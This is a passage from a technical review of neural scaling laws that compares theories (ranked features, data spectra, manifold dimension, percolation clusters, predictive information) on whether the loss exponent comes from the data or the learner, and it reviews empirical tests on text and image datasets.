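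Dropping the assumption that every feature takes the same number of parameters can also reconcile the refitted exponents. A data exponent of 0.366 implies a = 0.58. A parameter exponent of 0.348 then follows if the number of features learned grows as N^0.6, so that a model ten times larger learns only about four times as many features. With this change, the exponent claim holds only if all good learners share the 0.6 exponent.

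The assumption that each prediction depends on one quantum may also fail for language. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss on individual tokens across the Pythia models, a family of language models of different sizes trained on the same text. On most tokens, the loss fell over several increases in model size, which suggests that a typical prediction depends on several quanta.

### Directions ranked by size

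Much data consists of numbers that vary together rather than separate features. A small photograph, for example, is a few thousand such numbers. The covariance of a collection of photographs describes which of these numbers rise and fall together, and its spectrum ranks the independent directions of variation. The first direction might be overall brightness, and later ones describe finer detail. The eigenvalue λ_k is the variance along direction k.

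A linear learner outputs a weighted sum of its inputs. Gradient descent corrects its weight for direction k at a rate proportional to λ_k, the variance of the data along that direction, because directions with little variance contribute little to the gradient. With time measured in suitable units, the error remaining in that weight after time t is proportional to e^(−λ_k t), so a direction with a hundredth of the variance takes 100 times as long to learn.

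Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, worked out what happens when a linear network has hidden layers. Extra linear layers don't let the network represent anything new, but they change how it learns, since the gradient for each layer depends on the weights in the others. In a network with one hidden layer, let s be the strength with which an input direction predicts an output direction in the data, and let u be the strength of that connection in the network. In suitable units, u follows

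du/dt = 2u(s − u)

u starts at a small value ε, barely changes at first, then rises quickly and levels off at s. This takes a time of about (1/s)·ln(s/ε), so a connection with half the strength takes roughly twice as long. Nonlinear networks behaved similarly on the same small task, though Saxe and colleagues warn that this probably depends on the problem.

This is the result behind the idea that networks learn large eigenvalues first, but s is not an eigenvalue of the data's covariance. Saxe's group assume whitened inputs, which are preprocessed so that every direction has the same variance, so the learning order comes from the correlation between inputs and outputs. The bottleneck account uses the covariance of the dataset itself, so it requires the directions with the most variance to also be the most useful for the task.

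In some tasks, the target depends mostly on directions in which the data varies little. If two bird species differ only in fine feather detail, for example, a linear learner will spend a long time on brightness and background before its loss falls much. *Coupled Scaling* (2026) analyzes the general case in terms of how much of the target lies in the directions that the learner picks up at each speed. The spectrum has a simple relation to the loss when ranking the directions by eigenvalue and by target strength gives the same order. Otherwise, the loss depends on the joint distribution of eigenvalues and target strength, so the spectrum alone isn't enough to determine it.

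Suppose the rankings do agree, λ_k is proportional to k^(−(1+a)), and learning direction k reduces the loss by λ_k. By time t, gradient descent has learned the directions with λ_k above about 1/t, which extend to a rank proportional to t^(1/(1+a)). The remaining directions leave a loss proportional to t^(−a/(1+a)). If every step uses fresh examples and gradient noise is negligible, the loss falls with the number of examples with the same exponent, a/(1+a). This matches Hutter's exponent, with variance in place of frequency.

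### A spectral model with an exact solution

In *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022) began by examining the eigenvalue spectra of two real datasets. One was CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, each represented by 3,072 numbers, and the other was Wikipedia text converted into vectors of 768 numbers. From about the tenth eigenvalue onward, both spectra were close to a power law for a few orders of magnitude, with no gap separating signal from noise.

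Their model generates data with such a spectrum. Each example has M hidden components, and the variance of component k is proportional to k^(−(1+a)). The correct output is a random weighted sum of all M components, so there is always more to learn. The learner doesn't see the components directly. It sees N random mixtures of them and finds the best linear fit to D examples, with a penalty on large weights chosen to give the lowest test loss. As long as M is much larger than N and D, simulations give a loss close to

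L = L₀(1/N + 1/D)^a

The loss falls as N^(−a) when data are plentiful and as D^(−a) when parameters are plentiful. The parameter exponent arises because N mixtures can capture roughly N directions of variation, and the variance in the remaining directions, which is the tail sum from the ranked list, is proportional to N^(−a). The data exponent follows by symmetry, because a learner with too few examples misses directions in the same way as one with too few mixtures.

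The power law in this model comes from the data. It disappears when the components all have the same variance. When there is no noise and N exceeds M, the loss drops abruptly to zero as D reaches M, because the data have no more directions to learn.

The model also includes a small case where the exponent claim is true. In the exact solution for a = 1, a learner with N random mixtures has about 2.5 times the loss of one that uses the N directions with the largest variance. This ratio is the same at every N, so choosing better directions lowers the coefficient but doesn't change the exponent.

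Changing how the learner is fitted does affect the exponent. For a = 0.5, with the same spectrum and target, an exact fit has a data exponent of 1/2, while a single pass of gradient descent over fresh examples has an exponent of 1/3. Gradient descent learns slowly along directions with little variance, whereas an exact fit to noiseless data can use even slight variation. A defender of the bottleneck account can reply that slow optimisation is itself a bottleneck, and that 1/2 is the exponent once it is removed. *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (2026) gives this reply some support by citing proofs that accelerated algorithms designed for power-law spectra reach better exponents. If the reply is right, plain gradient descent would leave a bottleneck in place however long it ran, and its smooth power law would not reveal it.

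### The spectrum depends on the representation

So far, the spectrum has described the hidden components that generate the data. But a network works with its own representation of the data, and the formula uses the spectrum of that representation.

Maloney and colleagues show that a linear map of the photographs can't produce more than 3,072 useful directions, however many features it has. Passing the mapped values through a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, extends the power law to more directions as the number of features grows, but slightly reduces the value of a. The ReLU therefore makes the scaling law possible at large sizes, but because a becomes the exponent of the loss, the slope is shallower than the raw spectrum would suggest. They summarise this as "power-law in, power-law out", and conjecture that better architectures are better at preserving the power law. If so, the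 architecture affects the exponent even when the data follow a perfect power law.

Kernel regression predicts a new output from the training examples by using a function, called a kernel, that scores how similar two inputs are. Very wide networks trained in small steps behave this way, with a kernel that the architecture largely fixes before training starts. Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, show that if the kernel's eigenvalues on the data fall as k^(−(1+a)), and the target depends equally on all the kernel's features, the parameter exponent and the data exponent both equal a. The eigenvalues depend on both the kernel and the data, so two networks with different kernels can have different values of a on the same photographs.

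Several later papers separate the model's contribution from the target's. In *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression* (2025), a network's depth and activation functions govern how quickly the eigenvalues fall, while a separate exponent describes how hard the target is to learn, regardless of the model. *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks* (2020) cites an earlier result in which the loss exponent depends on the decay rates of both the target function and the kernel. But some kernels inherit their decay from the data. *Kernel ridge regression under power-law data* (2025) gives an example in which the kernel's exponent equals that of the input variances. *Learning between the peaks* (2026) derives both the kernel's decay and the target's from the covariance of the inputs, whereas most earlier work treated them as free parameters. For such models,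 one could in principle calculate the loss exponent from the data before training.

A real network can also change its representation as it trains, so the architecture's initial kernel may not fully determine how the network scales. *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) finds that this feature learning leaves the exponent unchanged when the initial kernel already suits the target, but can make it steeper when the target is hard for that kernel. Bahri and colleagues likewise observe that trained features scale noticeably better than random ones.

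These exponents apply only to the resource that is in short supply. If N is fixed and D keeps growing, the loss approaches a plateau set by N, and the gap above that plateau shrinks as 1/D. Bahri and colleagues call this the variance-limited regime and find the same exponent of 1 across several architectures and datasets. The exponent results from averaging over more examples, so a value near 1 measured this way is weak evidence about the structure of the data.

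### Fitting a smooth function piece by piece

*A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) derives a power law without a ranked list. It supposes that a network maps its inputs onto a surface, called the data manifold, whose number of dimensions, d, is far smaller than the number of pixels or tokens. Photographs of one object from every angle, for example, contain thousands of pixel values but vary in only a few ways. The network then has to learn a function on this surface, such as the probability of each possible label.

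The simplest learner divides the surface into N small cells and outputs one constant in each. Covering the surface with cells of side length r takes a number of cells proportional to r^(−d), so r is proportional to N^(−1/d). If the function's value changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance moved, the error within a cell is at most proportional to r. The squared-error loss is then at most proportional to r², and therefore to N^(−2/d).

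A network with ReLU activations does better because its output is piecewise linear, so it can match both the value and the slope of the function in each cell. The remaining error comes from the function's curvature. If the function is smooth with bounded derivatives, the error within a cell is proportional to r² and the squared error to r⁴, so the loss falls as N^(−4/d). Cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, gives the same exponent because its reducible part depends on the square of the error near the correct probabilities.

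With d = 8, halving the width of the cells takes 2^8 = 256 times as many parameters and divides the loss by 16, so the exponent is 0.5. With d = 50, the exponent is only 0.08. The small exponents found in language would then mean that text varies in many ways at once. Experiments have tested this prediction on several kinds of network.

Bahri and colleagues apply a similar argument to data. The distance from a new point to its nearest training example shrinks as D^(−1/d), so the data exponent of a piecewise linear fit is also 4/d. This conflicts with the ranked-feature model, in which the data exponent is always smaller than the parameter exponent.

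The 4 in the exponent 4/d depends on several assumptions about the learner. A ReLU network can have far more linear pieces than parameters, but Sharma and Kaplan argue that it can't adjust them all independently, so they count N adjustable pieces. A learner that fitted a quadratic in each cell would have an exponent of 6/d if the function were smooth enough. On the same eight-dimensional surface, constant, linear and quadratic fits therefore have exponents of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75.

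In the kernel version of the argument, Bahri and colleagues use a classical theorem about a kernel with t continuous derivatives on a d-dimensional surface. The kernel's kth-largest eigenvalue must fall at least as fast as k^(−(1+t/d)), and if the eigenvalues fall no faster, the exponent of the loss is t/d. The exponent again depends on both the data, which determine the dimension d, and the learner, which determines the smoothness t.

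Sharma and Kaplan also treat 4/d as a lower limit on the exponent, because a function with simple structure is easier to fit. Suppose a ten-dimensional surface combines two unrelated five-dimensional parts, and the target is the sum of a function of each part. A network that treats the surface as one problem has an exponent of 4/10, but one that discovers the split can learn each part separately, which could double its exponent to 4/5.

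Sharma and Kaplan define the surface by the features that matter for the task, and they allow that it, and therefore d, may depend on the architecture as well as the data. They predict that architecture affects the exponent mainly through d, but they think most improvements in architecture leave d nearly unchanged.

### What would make the exponent a property of the data

| Derivation | Supplied by the data | Assumed about the learner | Parameter exponent | Data exponent |
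|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked features | Frequencies falling as k^(−(1+a)) | Each feature needs equal capacity and equally many examples | a | a/(1+a) |
| Spectrum, one pass of gradient descent | Variances falling as k^(−(1+a)) | It learns each direction at a speed proportional to its variance | a | a/(1+a) |
| Spectrum, exact fit | Variances falling as k^(−(1+a)) | It sees N random mixtures of the components | a | a |
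| Smooth surface | Dimension d | It fits N adjustable linear pieces | 4/d | 4/d |

All four derivations support the form claim, since each derives a power law from some structure in the data, given a suitable learner. The exponent claim also requires every good learner to satisfy the assumption in the third column, and the evidence for that varies. It is fairly strong for the 4 in 4/d among ReLU networks, since networks of many shapes produce piecewise linear functions. It is weakest for kernels, where the architecture helps determine *a*. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) concludes that the exponents for a scarce resource depend on details of both the dataset and the model.

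The ranked-feature model appears to be the best support for the exponent claim, because in it the exponent a depends only on feature frequencies. But the model takes the list of features as given. A network that memorises products of numbers would have a different list from one that learns to multiply, and possibly a different a.

The bottleneck account predicts only that the data limit how large the exponent can be. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024) derives a result close to this. In its model, the data consist of many separate clusters, and the kth largest has a size proportional to k^(−(1+a)). Each cluster is a surface of dimension d with its own function to learn. When a network devotes n units of capacity to a cluster, the loss on that cluster falls as n^(−c/d), where c measures how well the network fits functions. The value of c is 2 if the network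 fits them with constant pieces and typically 4 if it uses linear ones. The network divides its capacity among the clusters to minimise the total loss.

If c/d is much larger than a, the network fits each cluster quickly, so the loss depends on how many clusters it has reached, and the parameter exponent is a. If c/d is much smaller than a, most of the loss comes from fitting the largest clusters poorly, and the exponent is c/d. With a = 1 and d = 8, constant pieces give an exponent of about 0.25 and linear pieces about 0.5. Fitting better curves within each piece raises the exponent until it nears 1, after which a better fit improves only the coefficient.

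This is a simple case of the bottleneck account, in which the measured exponent comes from the learner if it is weak and from the data if it is strong. Loss follows a power law either way, so a researcher can't tell from the shape of a single curve which exponent they have measured. Brill's ceiling also applies to independent units of capacity, and he leaves open how many of these a given number of parameters provides. Two architectures at the ceiling could therefore still have different parameter exponents.

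## Why natural data might have structure at every scale

The derivations so far begin with a ranked list of features, or a spectrum, that already falls as a power law. The bottleneck account must also explain why text and photographs have such structure. General explanations exist for the power laws in natural data, but some apply equally well to data with almost nothing to learn.

### Zipf's law and the spectrum of photographs

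According to Zipf's law, a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, so the tenth most common word appears about a tenth as often as the most common one. If the law held exactly for a vocabulary of 100,000 words, the frequencies would be as follows.

| Ranks | Number of words | Uses of the last word per million words | Share of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 10 | 8,270 | 24% |
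| 11–100 | 90 | 827 | 19% |
| 101–1,000 | 900 | 83 | 19% |
| 1,001–10,000 | 9,000 | 8.3 | 19% |
| 10,001–100,000 | 90,000 | 0.8 | 19% |

From the third row down, each row has ten times as many words as the one above, but each word is about a tenth as common. So a word picked at random from a page is about as likely to come from the rarest 90,000 words as from ranks 11 to 100.

Photographs have a similar balance. A picture is a sum of waves of light and dark, from broad ones that span the frame to ripples a few pixels wide. Ruderman reported in 1994 that in natural scenes the power of a wave, the variance it contributes, falls roughly as 1/f², where f is its spatial frequency. Doubling f quarters the power of each wave, but a picture has two dimensions, so there are four times as many waves between 2f and 4f as between f and 2f. Each doubling of frequency therefore contributes the same total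 variance. *Thermodynamics of natural images* (2008) adds that this scale invariance extends beyond such averages to the full distribution of local features.

In the previous section's models, the feature at rank k has a size proportional to k^(−(1+a)), where a is the parameter exponent. Zipf's law and the 1/f² spectrum both correspond to the borderline case a = 0. This holds for the spectrum because the number of waves with frequencies below f grows as f², which makes the variance at rank k proportional to 1/k. When a = 0, each tenfold increase in the number of learned features removes the same amount of loss rather than the same fraction, so the loss does not follow a power law. If ranked features explain the scaling of language models, the features' frequencies must fall faster with rank than they would under Zipf's law.

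### Mixing hidden causes

*The common patterns of abundance* notes that the sizes of cities and companies also follow Zipf's law, and treats this as an unsolved puzzle. *Zipf's Law Arises Naturally When There Are Underlying, Unobserved Variables* (Aitchison, Corradi and Latham, 2016) proposes a general cause. Zipf's law holds when surprise, the negative logarithm of an outcome's probability, is spread evenly over a wide range, as in the table, where each tenfold band of ranks has about the same share of the text.

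Most simple random processes produce outcomes whose surprise falls in a narrow range. If a hidden variable changes how surprising a typical outcome is, each value of the variable produces a narrow peak in the distribution of surprise, and a mixture of many peaks can cover a wide range. The mixture needn't be very flat to come close to Zipf's law, as long as it has no large gaps.

For words, Aitchison and colleagues used the part of speech as the hidden variable. There are few conjunctions, most of them common, and many nouns, most of them rare. Words as a whole follow Zipf's law, but words from a single part of speech mostly don't. Verbs are an exception, perhaps because they range from "is" to "gather". The part of speech explained 58% of the variance in surprise. The mechanism did poorly on antibody sequences from zebrafish. Sequence length, the proposed hidden variable, explained less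 than half of the variance in 12 of 14 datasets, and sequences of a single length already followed Zipf's law.

Random typing also produces Zipf's law. If someone hits letter keys and the space bar at random, the few possible short words each appear fairly often, while the many possible long words each appear rarely. Aitchison and colleagues simulated this with a four-letter alphabet and got a stepped version of the law from text with no grammar or meaning.

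### A coin with one thing to learn

Beren uses a biased coin to show why such a mixture may be useless for scaling. He spreads the possible biases over a logarithmic scale, but the calculation is easier if every bias is equally likely.

Suppose someone picks a coin's bias at random and flips the coin 100 times. A particular sequence with h heads has probability 1/(101 × C(100, h)), where C(100, h) is the number of sequences with h heads. All heads has probability of about 1%, while a given sequence with 50 heads has probability of about 10^(−31). If the sequences are ranked from most to least likely, then under Zipf's law, rank times probability would be constant. Many sequences are equally likely, so probability falls in steps as rank increases, but at the end of each step the product is between 0.02 and 0.13, over about 10^30 ranks.

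This data follows Zipf's law very closely, but the only thing to learn is the bias, which a model with one parameter can represent, so a larger model gains nothing. Beren's 2025 post relied on the power-law covariance of natural data, which he now considers insufficient. He argues that the predictive information has to follow a power law.

### Predictive information

Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby, in *Predictability, complexity and learning*, define predictive information as the information that the past of a sequence provides about its future. If S(T) is the entropy of a stretch of length T, meaning the average surprise of the whole stretch, the information that one stretch gives about the next is

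I = S(T) + S(T′) − S(T + T′)

Pure randomness cancels out of this formula, so a fair coin has zero predictive information even though it has the maximum entropy for a coin.

Bialek and colleagues distinguish three ways in which predictive information can grow with the number of observations, N. It stays finite for a repeating pattern, or for a sequence in which only the latest symbol matters. If the sequence follows a rule with K unknown parameters, predictive information grows as (K/2)·log₂N bits. For the biased coin, K = 1, so after a million flips only about 10 of roughly 720,000 bits are predictive. If no finite number of parameters is enough, predictive information can grow as a power, N^ν, with ν between 0 and 1. One example is learning a smooth probability distribution, where more data keep revealing finer detail. In one dimension, the number of details the data can resolve grows as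 the square root of N.

Ordinary statistics can hide these differences. Bialek and colleagues simulated three chains of a billion magnetic spins, each pointing up or down, with different rules for how the spins influence one another. The total entropy grew almost linearly with length in all three. After they subtracted the linear part, the remainder stayed constant in one chain, grew logarithmically in another and grew as a power law in the third.

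The rate at which predictive information grows gives a learning curve, the extra loss that an ideal predictor still has after N observations. For a rule with K parameters, this loss falls as K/N. If predictive information grows as N^ν, the loss falls as N^(−(1−ν)). So even the coin has a power law in data, with an exponent of 1, but none in parameters. A data exponent of 0.37, as in the refitted Chinchilla law, would require a ν of about 0.63.

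This makes Beren's idea of an upper bound precise, because no learner can do better than the ideal predictor on average. But the average is over all the processes that might have produced the data, weighted by their prior probability. A learner with part of the rule built in has less to learn from the data. The bound also applies only to scaling with data and doesn't constrain the parameter exponent.

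The source of the data doesn't have to be infinitely complex. Bialek and colleagues show that when a rule has very many parameters and observations are few, treating the rule as if it had unlimited parameters can give better predictions. Beren similarly argues that the world only has to be much more complex than the model.

### Covariance and capability

An essay on the forum LessWrong makes a further criticism based on covariance, which describes only how pairs of quantities vary together. In the solvable model of Maloney's group, covariance is enough to produce a scaling law, even with random features. The essay argues that data could share the covariance spectrum of natural language, and so produce the same smooth scaling curve, without giving a model any ability people would call intelligent. A power law in the loss would then not be evidence that a network has learned good representations.

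This objection to inferring capabilities from a smooth curve is sound, but it doesn't threaten the claim about the curve's form, since the power law would still come from the data. The essay goes too far in saying that covariance alone determines the curve, because the result for Maloney's model concerns linear fits. In the odd-or-even tasks of Michaud's group, the answer is uncorrelated with any single input bit, so a linear fit would learn nothing. The neural networks' loss still followed a power law.

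### A tree of distinctions

Beren thinks predictive information has structure at every scale because the world is hierarchical. Animals divide into phyla and eventually species, and a book divides into chapters, paragraphs and sentences. Lower levels of a hierarchy contain more distinctions, and each one matters less. If each level has ten times as many distinctions as the one above, and each distinction carries a tenth as much predictive information, every level carries the same total.

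Beren says the ratio between the totals of successive levels must be close to 1. If it is much lower, a small model can learn nearly everything from the first few levels. If it is higher, most of the information lies in details too fine for any model to reach, and the data look like noise.

A power law needs roughly the same ratio at every level, but the ratio doesn't need to be that close to 1. Suppose each distinction splits into b finer ones, and each level carries r times as much information as the one above, with r below 1. Learning the first j levels takes a number of features proportional to b^j and leaves a loss proportional to r^j. The loss therefore falls as n^(−a), where n is the number of features and a = ln(1/r)/ln b. With b = 10 and r = 0.5, a is 0.30. If model size is proportional to the number of features, this is close to the parameter exponents measured for language. At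 r = 1 exactly, the total information in an endless tree is infinite, as Beren acknowledges in a footnote.

Beren assumes, without establishing it, that a parent category's predictive information divides among its subcategories in the same way as its frequency. Subcategories divide up the occurrences of their parent, so the frequencies at each level add up to the same total. But a frequent distinction may be useless for prediction. Whether a bird in a story is a finch or a sparrow might determine much of the next page or none of it.

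He also extends the argument from trees to any combination of independent conditions, since the number of combinations grows as fast as the probability of each one shrinks. Fair coin flips also fit this description, though their outcomes are unpredictable. Twenty flips have 2^20 possible outcomes, each with probability 2^(−20).

Beren's other mechanism is the variety of large datasets. A chemistry textbook and a podcast contain different things to learn, so a dataset can have structure at every scale even if no single source does, provided the sources together cover a wide range of scales and don't repeat one another. This might explain why scaling laws first appeared on almost uncurated data, as he says they did.

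### Clusters on a grid

The ranked clusters in the previous section come from a random process that Brill proposes as a model of natural data. He represents possible inputs as points on a high-dimensional grid and joins two neighbouring points if the same function gives the right answer at both. Writing Python and playing chess, for example, call for different functions. He assumes that the input format has no special relation to the structure of the task, so he models the joins as random, each with probability p.

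Percolation theory, which physicists use to study how fluids seep through porous material, describes the resulting clusters. Above a threshold value of p, one giant cluster dominates, and the task is to fit a single function on one surface, as in the theory of Sharma and Kaplan. At the threshold, there are clusters of every size. In six or more dimensions, the kth largest cluster's size is proportional to k^(−2), so the ranked list has a = 1, and each large cluster is a four-dimensional surface. Below the threshold, the list is similar but lacks the largest clusters.

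For a strong learner, this predicts a data exponent of 0.5, somewhat higher than the 0.28 to 0.37 in the Chinchilla fits that Brill cites. The predicted parameter exponent is 1 if the number of independent units of capacity in a network grows in proportion to its parameter count. If that number grows with the network's width instead, Brill estimates an exponent of about 0.39 for the Chinchilla models.

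Brill tested the theory on simulated clusters at the threshold, with target values that changed by small random steps from point to point. His learner predicted each value from the nearest training point in the same cluster. After he fitted a scale factor for each cluster, the losses over 50 random seeds matched the predicted curves well. But he trained no neural networks, and he gave the learner each point's cluster and the full map of connections. The data-scaling test also couldn't distinguish between the theory's two mechanisms, fitting the surfaces and discovering new clusters, because both have an exponent of 0.5 for this learner.

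Nothing in the model pushes p towards the threshold. Brill suggests that people choose datasets that are worth learning, since data far below the threshold resemble noise and data far above it depend on too many dimensions. Beren similarly argues that general learners would be useful only in a world whose ratio is close to 1. Such selection would favour learnable data, but that doesn't show that natural text has this particular structure.

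### Measurements in real text

In the 1950s, Claude Shannon had people guess the next letter of a text and concluded that context beyond about 100 characters hardly helped. Hilberg later reanalysed Shannon's results and thought that uncertainty about the next letter was still falling as 1/√N, where N is the length of the context. This would make predictive information grow as √N.

Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, repeated the guessing game with four language models. On web text, the average surprise of the next character kept falling as the context grew to about 10,000 characters, though more slowly than Hilberg's rule suggests. On poetry, it seemed to level off. These curves show how much a trained model gains from reading more of one document, not from more training data, so they aren't scaling laws in themselves.

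The simplest explanation for the long decline is that, as with the coin, a reader gradually identifies one hidden variable, such as the topic. If so, Scheibner and colleagues point out, text on a known topic would have to be extremely predictable, with less than half a bit of uncertainty per character. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) instead attributes the decline to a reader gradually working out the text's effective grammar.

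Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues (2025), in *L²M*, measured something closer to predictive information. They used Llama 3.1 405B to estimate how much the first half of a passage reveals about the second, and found that this information grew as a power law with passage length over thousands of tokens in both old books and Wikipedia. They also constructed two families of artificial data with the same correlations between individual points. The information shared between halves grew as a power law in one family and only logarithmically in the other, so those correlations alone can't show which kind of growth a dataset has. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) cautions that entropy estimates for language converge so slowly that an apparent power law might not continue in longer texts, a concern for all such measurements.

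There is also some direct evidence of hierarchy. In *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026) used a language model to divide 925 stories into coherent pieces, then divide those pieces again, down to single tokens. The sizes of the pieces resembled those from a model that cuts each piece at random into at most four parts. The entropy of such random trees is about 2.5 nats (natural-log units) per token, close to the 2.56 measured on the stories themselves with a language model. Because random cuts produce similar sizes, the sizes alone don't show that the pieces are meaningful, though the language model's cuts did keep many more grammatical clauses intact than random cuts did. Zhong and colleagues did not measure how much each level of the tree helps to predict the text, so their results don't provide the ratio that Beren's argument depends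 on.

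## Predicting the exponent from the data, and changing the data to change it

If the data determine the exponent, researchers should be able to calculate it from measurements of the data and change it by changing the data. They have tried both. The early calculations worked well on artificial data but poorly on text. In 2026 a group calculated data exponents for transformers trained on two text datasets and came close to the measured values.

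### The dimension of the data

Sharma and Kaplan first tested their prediction of 4/d on data whose number of dimensions, d, they could control. They fed between 2 and 19 random numbers into a randomly weighted network, the teacher, and trained student networks of many sizes to reproduce its output. Every training step used new inputs, so the amount of data never limited the students.

They estimated d from the activations in a trained student's last hidden layer, by comparing each point's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In d dimensions, the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first for a fraction 2^(−d) of the points, which is half of them when d = 1 and about one in a thousand when d = 10. The estimates were close to 4 divided by the fitted parameter exponent, as predicted.

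Sharma and Kaplan also added the outputs of two teachers that each took a separate set of three numbers as input. The measured dimension roughly doubled, but the exponent stayed near its value for a single teacher, presumably because the students learned the two functions separately. Bahri and colleagues ran teacher-student tests with limited data and again found exponents close to 4/d.

Support for the prediction was weaker on real data. Sharma and Kaplan found that a small convolutional network trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs matched the prediction well, but the power laws were less clear on three other image sets. Bahri's group also found a less clear relation between exponent and dimension on standard images, using a convolutional network and a larger residual network.

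For language, Sharma and Kaplan measured a dimension d of at least 90 in a small GPT-2 model. If the parameter exponent equaled 4/d, the value of 0.076 from Kaplan's group would imply a dimension of about 53. Sharma and Kaplan consider this consistent with their theory because 4/d is only a lower limit on the exponent. But a lower limit of 4/90, or 0.04, excludes very few exponents that anyone has measured. The 0.076 also came from a fit without a constant, and the refitted Chinchilla value of 0.348 would imply a dimension of about 11. Text may not even have a single dimension, since the tokens within one passage gave an estimate of only about 7.

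These tests also measure the dimension inside a trained network. Even a perfect match would therefore relate two properties of that network, and the architecture could have influenced both.

### Data and usable context

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) bases its theory on two properties of the text. In this theory, more training text helps mainly because it lets a model use tokens from further back in the text.

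One property is the conditional entropy H_n, the average surprise at the next token for an ideal predictor that knows the n tokens before it. Extra context can't increase H_n. Cagnetta and colleagues assume that the gap between H_n and its limit shrinks as n^(−γ), where γ is a property of the text, not the compute exponent also written γ earlier.

The other property is how fast correlations between tokens fade with distance. For each pair of tokens, they count how often the second appears exactly n positions after the first, and subtract the frequency expected by chance. With their vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, this gives a table of about 67 million numbers for each distance n. The table's largest singular value measures the strength of its strongest pattern, and they assume this value falls as n^(−β).

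A model that sees only D tokens has to pick out these patterns from a sample, and the sampling error is proportional to D^(−1/2). The strongest pattern at distance n rises above this noise once n^(−β) exceeds D^(−1/2), which requires D to be larger than about n^(2β). The longest usable context therefore grows as D^(1/(2β)). If the model predicts almost perfectly from the context it can use, its reducible loss is that context length raised to the power −γ, so

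L − E ∝ D^(−γ/(2β))

The formula has no adjustable constants, but it depends on the model learning quickly within its usable context. If the avoidable error within that context falls as D^(−δ), the exponent of the total loss is the smaller of δ and γ/(2β). Cagnetta and colleagues expect δ to be the smaller in shallow networks, kernel methods and models that simply count word sequences. As in Brill's model of clusters, the data determine a single exponent for all strong learners, but a weak learner has its own.

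### TinyStories and WikiText

TinyStories is a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Counting pairs of tokens up to 200 positions apart gave Cagnetta's group a β of 0.88. They couldn't get γ by counting, because the number of possible contexts grows exponentially with length, so they trained transformers and measured the loss at each context length, using only contexts short enough that more training data barely improved the loss. This gave a γ of 0.325, so the predicted data exponent is 0.325/(2 × 0.88), or 0.185. By this calculation, doubling the usable context takes about 3.4 times as much text and lowers the reducible loss by about 20%.

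They then trained GPT-2-style transformers from scratch on larger and larger samples of the stories. They made several passes over each sample and tuned the learning rate, weight decay, batch size and number of passes. To make sure the amount of text was the main limit, they checked that larger models did no better. They did the same with WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

| Corpus | γ | β | Predicted data exponent | Fitted exponent, smallest five samples | Fitted exponent, all samples |
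|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.172–0.198 | 0.177–0.195 | 0.149–0.175 |
| WikiText | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.116–0.166 | 0.132–0.155 | 0.147–0.161 |

The fitted ranges are 95% intervals. On TinyStories, the fitted exponent falls as the fit includes larger samples, until its interval barely overlaps with the prediction. Cagnetta and colleagues expect some decline, because the theory fails once the usable context approaches the models' maximum context length.

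They also checked the mechanism by plotting a separate learning curve for each context length. If longer contexts simply need more data, dividing D by n^(2β) and multiplying the loss by n^γ should make all the curves coincide. They largely do, and on TinyStories the match gets visibly worse when β is set outside its margin of error. A LLaMA-style transformer was an exception, since its curves lined up best with β between 0.6 and 0.7. With β at 0.65, the formula would predict a data exponent of 0.25, although that model's overall loss is compatible with 0.185.

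Learning was also as fast as required where it was tested. In a GPT-2-style model trained on TinyStories, the loss for contexts of up to 12 tokens approached its limit with exponents larger than 0.185.

### How much the match supports the exponent claim

Cagnetta and colleagues tested the predicted exponent only on transformers. They used GPT-2-style models with two methods of encoding position on both corpora, and a LLaMA-style model on TinyStories only. They checked only γ with Mamba, which carries a running summary through the text, and infini-gram, which looks up matching word sequences of any length. All these models gave similar values of γ, which is good evidence that γ is a property of the text. This doesn't establish that Mamba's loss falls with the same data exponent as a transformer's.

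Cagnetta's group suggest that many deep architectures, perhaps including convolutional networks and state-space models such as Mamba, belong to one universality class and share the same exponent on any given dataset. But they don't regard γ/(2β) as a limit on every possible learner. They cite *Scaling laws and representation learning in simple hierarchical languages* (Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues, 2025), where transformers' results on artificial languages agreed with the theory, but convolutional networks did better.

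The tests were also small, with a usable context of only a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences, while current models can read more than 100,000 tokens at once. On WikiText, correlations fade at a different rate beyond about 32 tokens, so β describes only the shorter distances. The central estimate of γ comes from only three context lengths. Other researchers dispute whether the formula holds late in training.

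By their description, Cagnetta and colleagues fitted both γ and the data exponents to the raw loss, without subtracting a constant for the irreducible loss. Their test of the mechanism is still valid, because if the loss at D tokens equals the entropy at the usable context length, the slope of one curve determines the slope of the other, whatever the constant. But the fitted exponent of 0.185 is a slope of the raw loss, so it isn't comparable with the Chinchilla data exponents of 0.28 to 0.37.

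For the same reason, the gap between the two corpora doesn't refute Liu and Gore, who expect a data exponent of one third everywhere. A true exponent of one third gives a raw slope of about 0.185 where 56% of the loss is reducible, and about 0.14 where 42% is. Such curves would bend over a long enough range, so fitting a curve with a constant term to larger samples could show which explanation is right.

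### Changing the labels and the pictures

Bahri and colleagues changed the labels and the inputs separately. They merged the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs, into fewer, broader categories, then trained a wide residual network on samples of different sizes. The number of categories changed the loss but had no visible effect on the data exponent. Adding random noise to the photographs in CIFAR-10 changed the exponent markedly.

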